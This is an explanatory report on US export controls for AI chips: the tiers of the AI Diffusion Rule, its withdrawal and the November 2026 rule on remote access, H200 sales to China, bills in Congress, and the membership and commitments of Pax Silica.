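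Israel counts as a democracy on Freedom House's ratings, and engineers there design chips for Nvidia and Intel. Israel has no mutual defence treaty with the United States. Like Qatar, it is a major non-NATO ally, a legal status that makes it easier to buy American arms. BIS had exempted Israel from the 2023 licence requirement, so the Diffusion Rule would have left Israeli buyers worse off.

Diversion of chips to other countries is the most likely reason for the rule's treatment of Singapore, which Freedom House rates Partly Free. The city is a centre for middlemen in the chip trade. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18 per cent of its revenue to customers in Singapore but sent less than 2 per cent of its goods there. Most of that trade was probably legitimate, but it made it harder for American officials to track where chips ended up. Smuggling had also appeared elsewhere in the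 region, and Malaysia and Thailand were among the places that worried American officials.

### The Gulf monarchies in the same tier

BIS put the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar in tier 2 with Poland and Switzerland. If it had graded countries by regime, the three Gulf states would have ranked far below the other two. The rule also narrowed the gap that the 2023 licence requirement had opened between companies in Abu Dhabi and Warsaw, since both would have needed a licence for a large order.

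Officials could still have treated democracies and autocracies in tier 2 differently. The regulation, as reproduced by AGORA, let BIS add requirements for a national validated end user based on the security and foreign policy risks of its location. An Emirati applicant might therefore have faced stricter terms than a Polish one. But BIS would have decided this privately, company by company, and the rule gave democracies in tier 2 no right to better treatment.

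Carnegie's January analysis nevertheless describes the rule partly in terms of democracy, as an attempt by officials to stop American companies from moving computing power to "nondemocratic, nonallied states". The limits on cloud companies would have restricted such moves to the Gulf, but also to Portugal, a democratic ally to which the 7 per cent limit applied too.

### Objections from Europe, Israel and industry

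The Biden administration announced the rule on 13 January 2025, two days before its formal publication, and the European Commission objected the same day. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said in their *Joint Statement* that selling chips to the EU without limits was in America's interest. They called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

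The EU objected partly on legal and practical grounds, because goods normally move freely between its members. Under the rule, a German cloud company could have imported any number of chips into Germany, but it would generally have needed a licence or validated status to put a large number of them in its own data centre near Warsaw. A Polish competitor would have had to share Poland's allocation or seek validation itself. The rule would therefore have given companies choosing where to build in Europe a reason to prefer Germany.

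Members of the European Parliament made this argument in a formal question to the Commission, which they debated on 11 February. They feared for the single market and the EU's common approach to AI, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) had protested on 14 January that the rule treated EU members and NATO allies unequally.

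Poland reacted most strongly. According to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Jakub Wiśniewski, an undersecretary at the ministry, raised the matter with the American ambassador, Mark Brzezinski, on 15 January. President Andrzej Duda complained that Poland had ended up "in the second basket" (in a translation published by Small Wars Journal). Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) quotes Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, as saying that tier 2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence".

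The chip import limit did Poland little immediate harm. Dariusz Standerski, the deputy minister for digital affairs, told Polish radio that the country would use less than a tenth of its limit that year. In CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025), he says that the limit would not hold back Polish AI in 2025 or 2026, but that he worried about how to plan for later years because American decisions seemed arbitrary.

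Poland also had trouble finding out why it was in tier 2. Its embassy asked Washington for the reasoning, according to the Polish press agency PAP's report *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. Standerski later said that the outgoing administration had been unable to give a specific reason, according to *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*, a post on GrayCyan's company blog. If he was right, either BIS had a reason it would not share with an ally or nobody had worked one out for Poland in particular.

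Israel and India also complained about being left out of tier 1, according to the Carnegie Endowment's May article. Governments like these saw their place in tier 2 partly as an insult, regardless of how it affected their chip supply.

American industry objected for different reasons. Nvidia and the software and cloud company Oracle, which both stood to lose sales, lobbied hard against the rule, and Oracle called it "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". They argued that tier 2 countries would turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Officials replied that China could not yet make enough advanced chips for itself, let alone for export, and Carnegie's January analysis found no sign that Huawei had equipped a data centre abroad with its own advanced AI chips.

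### The case for the tiers

The administration cited trust and alliance to justify the rule in public as well as in writing. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the aim was a "trusted technological ecosystem", Polskie Radio reported. Administration officials told the New York Times that the rule would keep a transformative technology under the control of the United States and its allies (Swanson, 2025, *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.'s Global Spread*).

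The rule had supporters in both parties. In a letter of 2 January, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged the administration to go ahead. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, welcomed the approach in the Wall Street Journal. Three months earlier Amodei had proposed his entente of democracies, yet the rule kept most democracies in the same tier as the Gulf monarchies. The two positions are compatible because only the inner circle of his entente had to be democratic, though Poland and Switzerland would presumably have expected places in it.

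Supporters also argued that the limits would affect few countries. Harithas, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that the United States had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity and that tier 1 countries, including the United States, had over three-quarters. Most tier 2 countries had no plans for a cluster of 50,000 advanced chips. Standerski's figure for Poland supports this argument.

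Harithas was not persuaded. Malaysia, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had built their plans around much more computing power, and he thought that telling a country it was unlikely to win was very different from forbidding it to try. He also calculated that the ordinary allocation would have covered only about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, due later in 2025, so Poland's worry about later years was reasonable even if its limit was generous at first.

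Carnegie's May article proposed keeping the tiers but widening the first to include Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU. That would have removed the split in the single market and most of the anomalies among NATO members. The proposal was based on low risk, good markets and diplomatic goodwill, so it would also have admitted Hungary, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy. The article also recommended telling middle-tier governments that they could earn promotion to the top tier, which the Diffusion Rule had not mentioned.

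## Why was the rule withdrawn in May 2025, and what governs chip exports now?

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, but BIS declined to enforce most of it, and the Trump administration used individual licences and deals with particular governments to decide who got chips. On 19 November 2026 BIS published a new rule that abolished the tiers and made companies in Brazil, Singapore and three other countries apply for licences that they had not needed in practice.

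### The reasons for the withdrawal

BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". In another statement, quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the agency called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

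The complaint about second-tier status applied more to Poland and India than to the Gulf monarchies, which had needed licences since 2023 and still needed them after the withdrawal. BIS announced the withdrawal on the day President Trump arrived in Riyadh for a tour of the Gulf.

Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said the administration would share American AI with "trusted foreign countries around the world" and keep it from adversaries. He did not say what makes a country trusted. Neither reason for the withdrawal concerned how the tier 2 countries were governed.

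Nvidia had lobbied against the whole rule. After the withdrawal, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the assumptions behind the rule had proved wrong, because American controls had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Microsoft had urged the administration in February 2025 to drop only the numerical limits on tier 2 countries and keep the security standards for data centres.

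Anthropic wanted to keep the tiers but fix them. In April 2025 it proposed lowering the ceiling on small orders that needed no licence, which it thought smugglers could exploit. It also proposed larger allowances for tier 2 governments that signed security agreements with Washington. Supporters of a worldwide rule feared that Chinese companies would otherwise buy or rent chips in third countries. Jenner & Block wrote after the withdrawal that the concerns behind the rule remained. The administration's November 2026 rule supports that view, since it addresses both diversion and renting. It gives less support to the earlier limits on countries like Portugal, which the new rule does not restrict.

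Along with the withdrawal, BIS issued guidance on Chinese chips. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the guidance treated any use of Huawei's Ascend chips, anywhere in the world, as a violation of American export controls. The announcement on BIS's website is milder and mentions only alerting industry to the risks of using them. Either way, a country that found American chips hard to get had reason to hesitate before turning to China.

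### Eighteen months of unenforced law

The worldwide licence requirement remained in the Code of Federal Regulations because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. Exporters still legally needed a licence or a licence exception to send H100s to Warsaw, but BIS told its staff not to enforce the requirement.

BIS set out what it was still enforcing in July 2026, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. It applied the requirement to two sets of buyers:

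- Buyers in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from countries that were also in the more favoured groups A:5 or A:6.
- Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, wherever they operated.

The licence requirements were again roughly those of October 2023. Companies in Warsaw and São Paulo could once more buy chips without a licence, while companies in Riyadh needed one. The July rule made the UAE a special case by moving it from D:4 to A:5 but keeping the licence requirement for everyone except its government and certain approved companies.

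Crowell & Moring explain that the Diffusion Rule had moved the older requirement for companies with Chinese parents, for the most powerful chips, into the same part of the regulations as the new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could not be sure whether the older one still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in guidance issued on 31 May 2026.

The same guidance pointed exporters to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, but until further notice it let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had. Mondaq (2026) took the mention of voluntary disclosure as a possible sign of tougher enforcement and advised exporters to review their past sales.

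Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote about the withdrawal to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In a decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Commerce argued that it had only begun to repeal the rule and was using its ordinary discretion over enforcement. GAO accepted that the planned repeal was not yet a final act. But it concluded that a blanket promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, because it changed what every exporter had to do, and that Commerce should have sent the promise to Congress before it took effect. Congress could then have voted to overturn it.

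GAO's opinion did not oblige BIS to start enforcing the Diffusion Rule, but it left exporters at some legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. A company that relied on the press release to ship chips to Poland in June 2025 would have a good defence, but a later administration might not accept it.

BIS sent a replacement rule, "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House for final review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had described the planned rule as a streamlined framework for deploying American AI abroad. Press reports that month described a draft that would have required foreign governments seeking very large numbers of chips to offer security guarantees or invest in American data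 centres. If that draft was the withdrawn rule, it would have written the method of the Gulf deals into general law.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS formally repealed the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect at once, on 19 November, though the public can comment on it until January. It removes the worldwide licence requirement and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, lists the country allocations, the validated end user programme for data centres and the control on model weights among the deletions. American export law therefore no longer has a specific control on the weights of the most advanced models.

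Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the interim final rule restores the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. BIS will decide applications for those licences case by case. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

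Companies with an American headquarters or parent do not need a licence in the five countries as long as the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore expand in São Paulo much more easily than a Brazilian competitor. The new rule also drops the Diffusion Rule's cap on what share of its computing power an American cloud company could place in any one tier 2 country.

This table compares the position of a local company that wants many H100s and has no American or Chinese parent. BIS never enforced the requirements in the third column.

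| Buyer's country | Rules of October 2023 | Diffusion Rule as written | Enforcement from May 2025 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | No licence | No licence, after signing a certificate | No licence | No licence |
| Poland | No licence | Licence, with a national limit | No licence | No licence |
| Brazil | No licence | Licence, with a national limit | No licence | Licence |
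| Singapore | No licence | Licence, with a national limit | No licence | Licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence, with a national limit | Licence | Licence |

Poland has benefited from these changes and Brazil has been hurt by them, although Freedom House rates both Free. In July 2026 BIS allowed Emirati government agencies to receive AI chips without a licence, and four months later it began requiring one for Brazilian companies. Diversion risk may justify the decision on Brazil, but the countries' systems of government can't explain the two decisions together.

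The rule's other main change concerns renting chips. A company can train a model on chips it does not own by paying a data centre abroad to run the work and send back the results. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought.

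An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. The operator also needs a licence if it starts renting out this much computing power after the chips arrive, and operators already doing so have 90 days to get one. BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

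BIS also threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse position in its country groups for governments that tolerate evasion. Under this policy, a country's standing depends largely on how well it keeps American chips from Chinese companies, which an efficient autocracy may find easier than a democracy with a weak customs service.

BIS stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. (American officials now call AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.) According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the rule came out days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected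 of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

### The offer of an "AI alliance"

The new rule sets out which buyers need a licence. It gives foreign governments no way to improve their position, so they have had to negotiate with Washington directly. The administration made them a general offer in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*, a White House strategy paper. The plan proposes to export American hardware, models, software, applications and standards "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It warns that countries which cannot get American technology will turn to rivals.

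A country joins, in effect, by buying American technology and cooperating with American controls, since the plan sets up no membership list or council. The plan asks allies to adopt similar controls and not to sell China anything American companies may not sell it. If allies refuse, it proposes tariffs and the extension of American export law to foreign-made goods. These conditions concern trade and foreign policy, so a monarchy can meet them as easily as a republic.

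The Action Plan builds its alliance around the customers the United States wants to win, so the alliance resembles the outer circle of Amodei's entente more than Cohen and Fontaine's club of techno-democracies. But Amodei would ask countries to support the promotion of democracy in return, and the plan has no such condition.

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on the day the plan came out. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications for particular countries or regions. If Commerce selects a package, the companies can get diplomatic help and federal loans or guarantees. They still have to comply with export controls, so selection does not replace a chip licence.

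In October 2025, Commerce asked for public comments on how to run the programme. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, American officials added a scheme to include companies from partner countries in the packages, responding to a common complaint that foreign firms had little role except as buyers. The programme approved no packages in its first seven months, while direct talks between governments had already produced large chip deals in the Gulf.

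Bilateral deals can fit each country's risks better than a uniform quota. Washington can ask more of a government with close ties to China and give more to one that accepts inspections. But other countries cannot easily see what they would have to do to get the same terms. A government left out today, as Poland was in January 2025, would have no published list to object to, and a future president could change its terms without consulting it.

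### H200 sales to China

Every version of the coalition assumes that China is outside it and that outsiders go without the best chips. The administration weakened the second assumption in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Nvidia was already selling a better generation of chips, Blackwell, which remained off limits to China.

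BIS carried out the decision in January 2026 through *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It had previously applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for such chips. Under the new rule, it would review applications case by case if a chip's total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was also below a set limit. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, which is under the TPP limit.

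The exporter had to limit sales of a chip to China to half the volume sold to American customers, screen its buyers, and show that making chips for China would not take factory capacity away from American orders. The rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. Because TSMC makes them in Taiwan, testing brings them through American customs, where the government can collect its share as an import tariff.

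Under the 2026 policy, Nvidia could apply to send China up to half as many H200s as it sold in the United States, or 500,000 if it sold a million. The Diffusion Rule's ordinary allocation would have let Poland, India or Saudi Arabia license about 50,000 chips of the same computing power over three years. The 2026 policy still treated China worse in other respects, since China could not get Blackwell chips and BIS could refuse any order. Chinese officials, who want domestic chipmakers to grow, were also slow to let companies buy H200s.

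The administration's supporters argue that selling chips to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology and takes customers from Huawei. Nvidia and Oracle had made the same argument about tier 2 countries. It holds only if China cannot or will not use imported chips while it builds up its own industry, and the Chinese government has made clear that it wants to do both. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei, whose entente strategy relies on denying chips to adversaries, compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

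The H200 decision makes membership less valuable to a country deciding whether to align with Washington. Japan and the Netherlands gave up sales of chipmaking equipment to China to help maintain an American lead, and Washington then permitted sales of a powerful American chip to China. Members still get newer chips and more certainty, but a state outside the bloc might now expect to get slightly older chips without joining.

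### Bills to limit the president's discretion

The president could make this change without a vote because Congress has left most decisions on export controls to the executive. Several bills would take back some of that discretion. None makes democracy a condition for receiving chips, and their effects on partner countries would differ a good deal.

The **GAIN AI Act** would require chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Partner countries would not be placed last with those countries, but they would not get the American customers' priority either. Microsoft supported the bill and Nvidia opposed it. The Senate put it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December.

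Partners would notice the **Chip Security Act** more. Members of both houses introduced it in May 2025 to make sellers equip exported AI chips with a way to verify their location and tell BIS if chips turn up in the wrong place. Data centres in Warsaw and Riyadh alike would have to accept this. Its supporters say that better tracking would let Washington approve exports to friendly countries with more confidence. Nvidia has objected that built-in tracking could create security weaknesses and put off foreign buyers.

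The AI Overwatch Act would treat sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries much like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress, which would have 30 days to block a sale. The bill would also make exports to partners easier by letting approved American companies send chips to their own data centres in friendly countries without individual licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, a week after the H200 rule came out.

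The **MATCH Act**, introduced in spring 2026, would give partner governments a deadline to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. If they missed it, the United States would apply its own restrictions to their companies. The main targets would be the Netherlands and Japan, so the bill would put the heaviest pressure on two democratic allies in tier 1 and very little on any Gulf monarchy.

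A fifth bill, from the Republican congressman Michael Lawler, would extend export controls to remote access. ABC News reports that it has passed the House. BIS has since imposed a control of this kind by regulation, but a later administration could repeal the regulation much more easily than a law. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

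## Who belongs to Pax Silica, and what do its members agree to?

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 offered countries an "AI alliance" that had no membership list. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, which has one. Its members want the supply chain behind AI, from mines and power stations to chip factories and data centres, to depend less on China. A government joins by signing a declaration of about 500 words. By the end of June 2026 the United States, 22 other countries and the European Union had signed. The signatories include Qatar, the UAE and Kazakhstan, all of which Freedom House rates Not Free.

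### What the declaration commits members to

Seven governments signed the Pax Silica declaration at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) gives the full text, in which most sentences begin with verbs such as "affirm", "recognize", "encourage" and "seek". The signatories set up no secretariat, budget or voting procedure, and the declaration sets no penalty for ignoring it. The European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

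The declaration is most definite about trade. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to buy from suppliers who follow fair market practices. They encourage joint work on many technologies, from advanced AI models and chips to minerals refining and energy. They also want to coordinate against overcapacity and dumping. These are the usual Western complaints about Chinese industry, though the declaration does not name China.

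The signatories stress cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. This wording lets each government keep its own export controls. The Action Plan had asked allies to copy American controls, but a country can sign the Pax Silica declaration without changing any of its laws.

### Whether members get better access to chips

Some reports describe membership as a way to get American hardware. According to Gulf News' *Pax Silica*, access to everything from Nvidia chips to advanced chipmaking machines "stays largely inside the bloc". Saeed Al Hajeri, the minister who signed for the UAE, said joining gave his country access to technology "that a lot of countries do not have". He also expected faster treatment from the American committee that screens foreign investments for security risks, as The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*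 (2026) reports.

The declaration promises much less. The signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They do not mention a quantity of chips, an exemption from licensing or a faster investment review.

American export rules do not follow the membership list either. Singapore was one of the first seven signatories, yet on 19 November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for AI chips bound for Singaporean companies. French companies need no licence, although France has been one of the grouping's harshest critics. Qatar signed two days before the UAE, but BIS promoted only the UAE to its most favoured country group that July. The Dutch company ASML sells many of its best chipmaking machines to TSMC in Taiwan, which has taken part in Pax Silica only as a guest.

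Membership in Pax Silica did not guarantee access to American models. In June 2026, the month of the second Pax Silica summit, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered British and Japanese users as well as Chinese ones. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) reports that a State Department official, asked about the matter, said American dominance in technology was compatible with protecting critical technologies, and that Pax Silica rested on that understanding.

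Signing may still help informally. BIS decides many licences case by case, and a government whose officials regularly meet their American counterparts probably gets a better hearing. But the declaration contains no promise that a member can cite if its application fails.

### Who has joined, and when

Early accounts differ on who founded Pax Silica because some include countries that attended the first summit without signing. The Netherlands and the UAE sent delegations to Washington in December 2025 but did not sign. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* nevertheless names both among the countries that formed the alliance, and lists Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, as guests. The table below includes only signatories.

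| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar (12 January), UAE (14 January) | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| Before the June summit | Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden | 14 |
| Week of the June summit | European Union, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Italy, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |

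Press counts of Pax Silica's members in June vary slightly. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted 22, with Italy yet to join, while *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (IANS, 2026) reported 24 member countries, which is right if the EU counts as a country. *The Chip Enclosure* (Vargas, 2026) confirms that Italy joined that week.

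The list has probably grown a little since. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August. The Lithuanian government has posted a copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on an official website, which suggests that Lithuania has joined or at least considered joining.

**The European Union.** The European Commission signed for the whole EU, according to its announcement of 25 June, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Six member states had signed separately by the end of that week. France had not, and French critics have called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to Tao's article. They think it contradicts the EU's aim of relying less on foreign technology. It is unclear what the EU's signature means for a member state that has not signed, but this matters little because the declaration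 is not binding.

**Canada** attended the first summit as a guest and had still not joined after the second. Bean, who works on technology policy at the think tank ORF America, notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the membership inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers Pax Silica the grouping best placed to keep the American lead.

Saudi Arabia was not among the 24 either. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who created Pax Silica, said in January that talks with Riyadh were in their "early stages". According to Gulf News' *Major move*, he did not say whether Washington would invite Saudi Arabia to join, but pointed out that the two countries had already negotiated a large AI deal. That deal may give Riyadh less reason to join quickly.

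Bahrain's status is more confusing because of a second document, a statement on AI signed at the June summit. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) that 35 countries and regions signed it, and several reports treat all 35 as members of Pax Silica. *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (Middle East AI News, 2026) is one of them, but it also explains that Bahrain signed without having been admitted to the grouping.

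The statement covers a different subject from the declaration. In the text, which Japan published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the 35 signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, plan joint research on energy and minerals, and hope to attract private investment in data centres. They will also "explore opportunities" to export AI technology together. Helberg summed this up as approaching AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. A government can endorse all this without taking a position on Chinese suppliers, which may explain why more governments signed the statement than the declaration.

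### The test for admission

The National reported in January that Helberg calls Pax Silica a "real coalition of capabilities". On this view, a country qualifies by having something the AI supply chain needs. Most of the recent members do. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Chile and Argentina mine lithium, Kazakhstan has a wide range of critical minerals, and a good deal of the world's trade passes through Panama.

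The State Department has published no membership criteria, however, and capability does not explain the absence of Canada, which has minerals, energy and a strong AI research community, or Taiwan, which makes most of the world's best chips. Washington evidently weighs diplomatic considerations too. In January, Helberg said that bringing Israel and Qatar into one framework "effectively fast-tracks diplomatic normalisation" between them.

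A month later he told Jewish Insider that, by signing, the two countries had agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". This is his interpretation and does not appear in the declaration, and he was talking about the hostility between the two states, not their systems of government. But the principle applies equally well to systems of government, and no American official has publicly named one that would disqualify a country.

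Neither the December declaration nor the June statement mentions democracy or human rights. The closest is the June statement's reference to "shared values of entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law". Journalists sometimes add the word "democratic" themselves. Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the members as "trusted democratic partners", where the declaration has only "trusted partners". Pax Silica also has no equivalent of the human rights conditions that the AI Diffusion Rule set for validated companies.

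American officials talk about values with governments they like. When Argentina joined, Helberg praised a great "convergence of values" between the Trump administration and President Javier Milei's, according to Idiart (2026), in *EE.UU. destacó la alianza estratégica con la Argentina*. Kazakhstan joined in the same week, so such a convergence was clearly not a condition of membership.

### The members compared with tier 1

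The next table uses Freedom House's ratings for 2025 and leaves out the United States and the EU. Its last row covers the partners that signed another declaration in San Francisco in November 2026.

| Group | Partners | Free | Partly Free | Not Free | In tier 1 of the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, January 2025 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| First Pax Silica signatories, December 2025 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
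| Pax Silica, end of June 2026 | 22 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Most members of Pax Silica are democracies, but the proportion is lower than in tier 1. India, the Philippines and Singapore are Partly Free.

The United States drew up these two lists of trusted AI partners within eighteen months of each other, but they overlap less than one might expect. More than half of the Pax Silica partners had been in tier 2. Eight of the eighteen tier 1 partners had not signed by the end of June: Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Ireland, New Zealand, Spain and Taiwan. Five of these are in the EU and so have at most an indirect connection to Pax Silica through the Commission's signature.

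The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. BIS asked where a powerful chip would be safe, while the State Department wants minerals, ports, energy and capital, and has to turn to the countries that have them. A mistake by the State Department also does less harm, since admitting a country to Pax Silica does not send it any chips.

### Projects, money and the protests in the Philippines

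Helberg has tried to give the grouping substance through projects, but few had produced much by late 2026. On 26 March the State Department announced it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. It hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record showing how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

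A customs project in Panama is further along. Under the plan, companies shipping AI hardware would register their cargo on a digital platform, which would check each shipment cryptographically and use AI to estimate its risk. Approved shippers would get through customs faster, and inspectors could concentrate on suspicious cargo. The same records could help catch smuggled chips. The State Department offered up to $50 million and invited applications on 12 August, due eight days later. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the award.

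Other plans include a training programme with Stanford University and an "economic security zone" for minerals in Kazakhstan. Bean thinks Pax Silica needs visible investments soon, because partners who see no benefits may turn to other suppliers.

The most contested project is an industrial hub in the Philippines that would cover roughly 4,000 acres and combine data centres with minerals processing and chip packaging. Demonstrators gathered outside the American embassy in Manila in August, and tens of thousands of people were protesting by the time of the San Francisco meeting, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

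The protests show a burden of hosting that diplomatic texts leave out. A hub takes land, water and electricity from particular places, and people who live there may object even if their government has signed. In the Philippines they can object through street protests and elections. The UAE and Qatar barely tolerate public protest, so an investor there faces less risk of delay from local opposition. A coalition that chooses sites by how quickly it can build will therefore tend to favour autocracies, whatever its members think of them.

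### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, Helberg gathered ten governments in San Francisco for what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. They signed the *San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity*. The ten were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They were also the first ten countries to sign the original declaration.

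Pax Silica now has something like the inner group of Amodei's entente, but countries joined that group by signing early, whether or not they were democracies. It includes two closed autocracies but not Germany or Norway. Its members have no more formal power than the other signatories, though they had the first chance to write the next text.

That text is more specific than the first. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's release, sets out two categories of things the signatories want to protect:

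- Sensitive technologies include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft could give a hostile state a military advantage or undue economic leverage.
- Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

The signatories agree that protecting these is a shared task and that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". They propose five working groups on policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in major industries, supply chain cooperation, secure hubs for trade, and the security and resilience of AI technology.

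The declaration does not restrict trade. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 points out in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that the signatories have not drawn up a common list of controlled technologies or set binding limits on exports to China. The working groups could produce such a list later, but each government would still have to write it into its own law. That week's binding measure was a unilateral US rule on renting chips, which BIS published four days after the meeting.

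Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days, according to a Financial Times report cited by 凤凰网. Some EU governments worried that the broad definitions might limit their freedom to regulate technology. Articles from 25 November and 3 December still referred to ten signatories.

China's government objects to the arrangement. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said on 16 November that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not draw lines by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the ten of building "an exclusive small circle" and of blockading the AI supply chain.

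The complaint about ideology does not fit a grouping that includes Sweden, India and Qatar. The complaint about exclusivity is stronger, since Washington decides whom to invite and has published no way for an outsider to qualify. "Blockading" overstates what the signatories have agreed to, because Pax Silica itself does not stop shipments to China; that is done by American export controls, which predate the grouping.

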